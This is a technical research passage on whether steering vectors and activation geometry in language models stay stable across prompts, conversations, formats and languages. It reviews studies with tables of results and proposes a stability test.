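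To test whether the direction has changed, one would fit a new probe on activations from inside the conversation, using the role's view as the label, and test it on unseen questions. If the old direction separates these statements as well as the new one does, the direction stayed the same and the statements' representations moved. If only the new direction separates them, the geometry changed. Another probe, trained inside the conversation on the true answers, would show whether the model still encodes those answers somewhere. The old direction still separates the general questions, which is evidence against a wholesale change.

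These probes read activations after the answer, so they can't show what the model used to produce it. For steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer was Yes. Without any earlier text, pushing activations along this direction made Yes more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made No more likely on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, the push had a similar effect with and without the conversation.

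The effect reversed in one of the two conversations. The direction itself may have reversed, but steering too strongly can also move the output the wrong way, whether the vector is added or subtracted, as seems to have happened with refusal in Qwen and Llama. Repeating the test at lower strengths and with the vector subtracted would distinguish these explanations. If the direction has reversed, subtracting the vector should make Yes more likely.

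### Shapes that the prompt creates

A prompt can also change how a model arranges familiar words in its activations. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. (This Park is not the one who formalized the linear representation hypothesis.) They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk across the grid, a long list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before, and had the model continue it. With enough text, the words' average activations formed a grid in their first two principal components. The researchers repeated the experiment with a ring, showing the model pairs of neighbours. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

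The study measured this change with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. Dividing it by the same sum over all pairs removes the effect of overall size. For example, suppose four words lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and four links join neighbouring words in a ring. If the links run along the sides, the energy is 4 out of a total of 8, or 0.5. If two of them run along the diagonals instead, it is 6 out of 8, or 0.75. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly.

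They also prove that if the activations minimize this energy without collapsing together, plotting them on their first two principal components will reproduce the graph. The plot therefore shows that neighbouring words have similar activations, but it doesn't explain why. Each word in a random walk is a neighbour of the word before it, so the same plot could appear if each activation merely included a little of the previous one.

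Their intervention is better evidence that the model uses the positions. They moved the last word's activation to another word's position and checked whether the most likely next word was a neighbour of that other word:

| Intervention | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| Two components moved | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components moved | 77% | 68% | 42% |

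The most relevant test for steering uses the days of the week, which already form a ring. Park, Lee and colleagues linked the days in a shuffled order. The calendar ring stayed in the first two components, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough text, the model's predictions followed the shuffled order. Someone who had fitted the calendar ring on ordinary sentences would find it intact and might conclude that it was safe to steer along, even though the current task depends on the shuffled ring. Moving the activation along each ring separately would show which one controls the answer.

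A shape can also appear in the activations without helping the model. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the random walks with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models continued a walk well when it was part of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens, although the activations matched the graph equally well in both cases.

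In a second task, the prompt gave the walk first and then examples of a rule such as "two steps down the grid". The models got about 40 per cent right on a 4-by-4 grid. When the prompt instead listed every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent, so the difficulty of the rule alone does not explain the lower scores. The words' activations also matched the graph less well in the examples than in the walk. A shape found in one part of a prompt may therefore be missing at the later tokens where someone wants to steer.

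### A direction that stays while its content changes

A vector can also keep the same meaning but produce a different answer in every prompt. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts, such as what Alice eats and then what Bob eats, and asked about one person. For each list, Zhou took the activation at the last token of the question about Bob and subtracted the activation at the last token of the question about Alice. The ordinal vector is the average of these differences over many lists.

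This vector means "the second fact instead of the first", not "Bob instead of Alice". In a new list where Petra eats buckwheat and Freya eats amaranth, adding it to the question about Petra makes the model answer "amaranth". The activation for a question about fact p in context C is roughly

h = c_C + a_p

where c_C is a shift specific to the context and a_p is an "address" shared by all contexts. Subtracting two activations from the same context removes the shift.

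| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the vector with the change in new two-fact lists | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between vectors from lists in opposite orders | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Intended answer in new four-fact lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| The same, using the receiving list's own change | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Intended answer in short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |

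Random vectors of equal length gave the intended answer in at most 0.01 per cent of cases. A high cosine does not guarantee a strong effect. Llama's cosine in two-fact lists was about as high as Qwen's, but Llama's vectors for four-fact lists worked less than half as often as Qwen's.

The negative cosines show how a stable direction can look unstable. Someone who collected only examples in which Alice came first might call the result an "Alice to Bob" vector, but on a list that starts with Bob, it would point in almost exactly the wrong direction. When Zhou rearranged the facts for Qwen, vectors chosen according to the original pair of questions worked in 9.0 per cent of cases, and vectors chosen according to the new order worked in 69.7 per cent. A vector that fails in a new context may therefore never have encoded what its name suggests, so the failure alone doesn't show that the geometry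 has changed.

The shared addresses explain 66 per cent of the variation between questions in new lists for Qwen, 49 per cent for Llama and 29 per cent for Gemma. They also exist only at some depths, so a check at one layer is weak evidence about the next. In one test on Gemma, the ordinal vector worked in 44.3 per cent of cases at block 22 and in none at block 23, where the activation starts to contain the answer itself.

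### Examples and steering on one scale

Sometimes a vector only seems to change because the prompt has moved the model's starting point. Bigelow and colleagues describe the log-odds of an answer that matches a persona as

log-odds = b + am + γN¹⁻ᵅ

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples of the persona in the prompt, and b is the starting value. The constant a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how quickly the evidence from the examples accumulates. With α between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

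If b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a strength of 1 moves the log-odds from −6 to −4 without examples and from −1 to 1 with 25 examples. These are the two inputs from the Yes/No table, so the vector seems about thirty times as strong with the examples when measured in probabilities.

The formula also predicts how many examples make the persona's answer more likely than not:

N* = ( −(am + b)/γ )^(1/(1−α))

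With the same constants, reaching the crossover point takes 36 examples without steering, 16 at a strength of 1, and 64 at a strength of −1. For five personas, the predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. A conversation can therefore bring a model close to the crossover point without visibly changing its behaviour, and a small further change then has a large effect.

This is good evidence that steering has a steady effect as examples of the same kind accumulate. But Bigelow and colleagues tested held-out steering strengths but no new kinds of context, and all the examples favoured the same persona. If *a* is fixed, adding examples cannot reverse the effect of steering. So if the reversal after the chakras conversation still appears under stricter controls, *a* must depend on the context. Bigelow and colleagues also found that vectors computed from prompts with several examples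 steered less well than vectors of equal length computed from a single question, though they could not explain why.

### Transfer across formats, languages and models

How well a vector transfers to another format depends on how one builds it. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads that help a model carry out a task shown by examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) computed function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation in three formats, which were open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions.

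Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, so the format accounted for most of their direction. Opiełka and colleagues then chose other heads, whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, and called the result a concept vector. The table shows what the antonym vectors did to a prompt that ended with "salty", with the largest changes in percentage points:

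| Vector built from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French examples | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French fragments are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", so the French vector transferred the language as well as the relation. Concept vectors were more consistent but generally had smaller effects, and hardly any on prompts without examples. A difference-in-means vector should contain less information about the prompt format, because both of its averages come from prompts in the same format. Some of that information evidently remains, since Braun and colleagues got very different vectors for the same behaviour from different types of prompt.

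Transfer between languages also has limits. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that steering vectors transfer better between languages with similar representations, and that they work best on data resembling their training data. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), a refusal direction transfers among languages in which the model is well aligned, but not from languages in which the model is weakly aligned.

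Zhou found the same signs of the cosines in fourteen base and instruction-tuned models but computed a separate vector for each, so this is evidence that the models share an organization, not that they share a vector. The reversal was weakest in the base version of Gemma-3-4B, with a cosine of −0.44, compared with −0.82 in the tuned version. Training can change the organization completely. In OLMo-2-7B, vectors from lists in opposite orders had a cosine of +0.98 after 5 billion training tokens, as if the model identified facts by name, but −0.61 after 42 billion. The multilingual steering paper cites work by Cao and colleagues that did move vectors between models of the same architectural family, for concepts such as power-seeking.

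### Drift through long texts

Activations change as a text gets longer, even without a change of topic or role. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how many dimensions the activations of two language models occupy at each position in ordinary text, and found that the number rose steadily. The correlation between activations a fixed number of tokens apart also varied with their position in the text. In artificial data with constant statistics, neither measure changed much.

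Up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the activations of the preceding 500 tokens. In 4,096 dimensions, 500 random vectors would capture only about 12 per cent. But real activations vary mostly in a limited number of directions, so even 500 tokens from an unrelated text would capture more than 12 per cent. The share due to this context must therefore be less than 80 per cent.

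A fixed vector can still work after this kind of drift. If the earlier text shifts all activations by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same, as in Zhou's lists. Curved methods are more sensitive to drift because they first have to locate the activation on the curve. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1 and the context shifts everything by 0.5. A day at (0, 1) moves to (0.5, 1), and a method that still uses the old centre calculates its angle as 63 degrees instead of 90, an error of about half the spacing between days. Gupta and colleagues found shifts in web text that moved all seven days together. Subtracting the average activation of the current context would remove the error, if this average can be estimated.

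### A test for stability

The test should use contexts that differ in one respect at a time, such as no earlier text, a long unrelated text, a conversation on the topic, a role that contradicts the usual answers, a different format, or a different language. The questions should be the same in every context, with some general and some about the topic.

The check requires refitting the direction, the shape and the output metric G in each context, at the layer and token where the steering will happen. This takes many examples. Braun reports that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples vary so much that the noise hides real differences between types of prompt. Fitting everything twice, on separate halves of the data, measures the noise. A difference between contexts counts as real only if it is larger than the difference between the halves.

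To compare two steering vectors v and w, one can replace the ordinary cosine with

vᵀGw / √( (vᵀGv)(wᵀGw) )

where G comes from the context in which the vectors will be used. Unlike the ordinary cosine, this number survives a change of coordinates. It measures whether two small pushes change the model's predictions in the same way. With G = diag(100, 1), the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.80, but this measure gives 0.83. Within one model and layer an ordinary cosine is still meaningful, but it gives full weight to differences that have little effect on the output.

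To compare shapes across contexts, one can insert the old centroids one at a time into prompts from the new context and record the model's predictions. The Hellinger distances between these predictions don't depend on the coordinates used for the activations. If they match the distances obtained with centroids fitted in the new context, the later layers process the two shapes alike. Finding a linear map from the old centroids to the new ones is not enough, because one almost always exists for seven points in thousands of dimensions.

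For output metrics, we can check whether the ratio uᵀG₂u / uᵀG₁u is the same in every direction u. If it is, one correction suits both contexts. In the earlier example with G₁ = diag(100, 1) and G₂ = diag(1, 100), the ratio ranges from 0.01 to 100. There, uᵀG₂u is almost four times as large for the step that was best under G₁ as for an uncorrected step, so a correction from another context can be worse than no correction.

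Similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar effects, so the last part of the test is to steer. One adds the old vector and the refitted vector in the new context, at equal length and with both signs, and records the change in log-odds for each input. One then repeats the comparison at equal off-target KL divergence. Dividing the old vector's effect by that of the context's own change gives a measure of transfer. In Zhou's four-fact lists, this ratio is 87 per cent for Qwen, 56 per cent for Gemma and 39 per cent for Llama. Opiełka and colleagues also compare the whole prediction, using the KL divergence between the model's outputs under the two vectors.

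| Old vector | Refitted vector | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The direction is stable enough | Keep the old vector |
| Fails or reverses | Works | The direction changed, or never encoded the intended concept | Look for what the old vector encodes, or use one vector per context |
| Fails | Fails | The later layers don't use the representation here | Try another layer or token, or a prompt |
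| Works | Fails | The new fit is poor | Add examples and check the labels |

Researchers have run parts of this test for fixed vectors, but much less of it for output metrics and curved paths. The closest result for output metrics is Picozzi's averaged metric, which also worked on new prompts.

For curves, the shuffled weekdays show that a ring can persist when the prompt contradicts it, and Wurgaft and colleagues steered along a grid that a model had learned from its prompt. However, Wurgaft and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues, and *Curveball Steering* all tested their paths on the same kind of prompt used to fit them. A direct test would fit a weekday curve on ordinary questions, steer along it after a long prompt with the days in shuffled order, and compare the result with steering along a curve fitted on that prompt.
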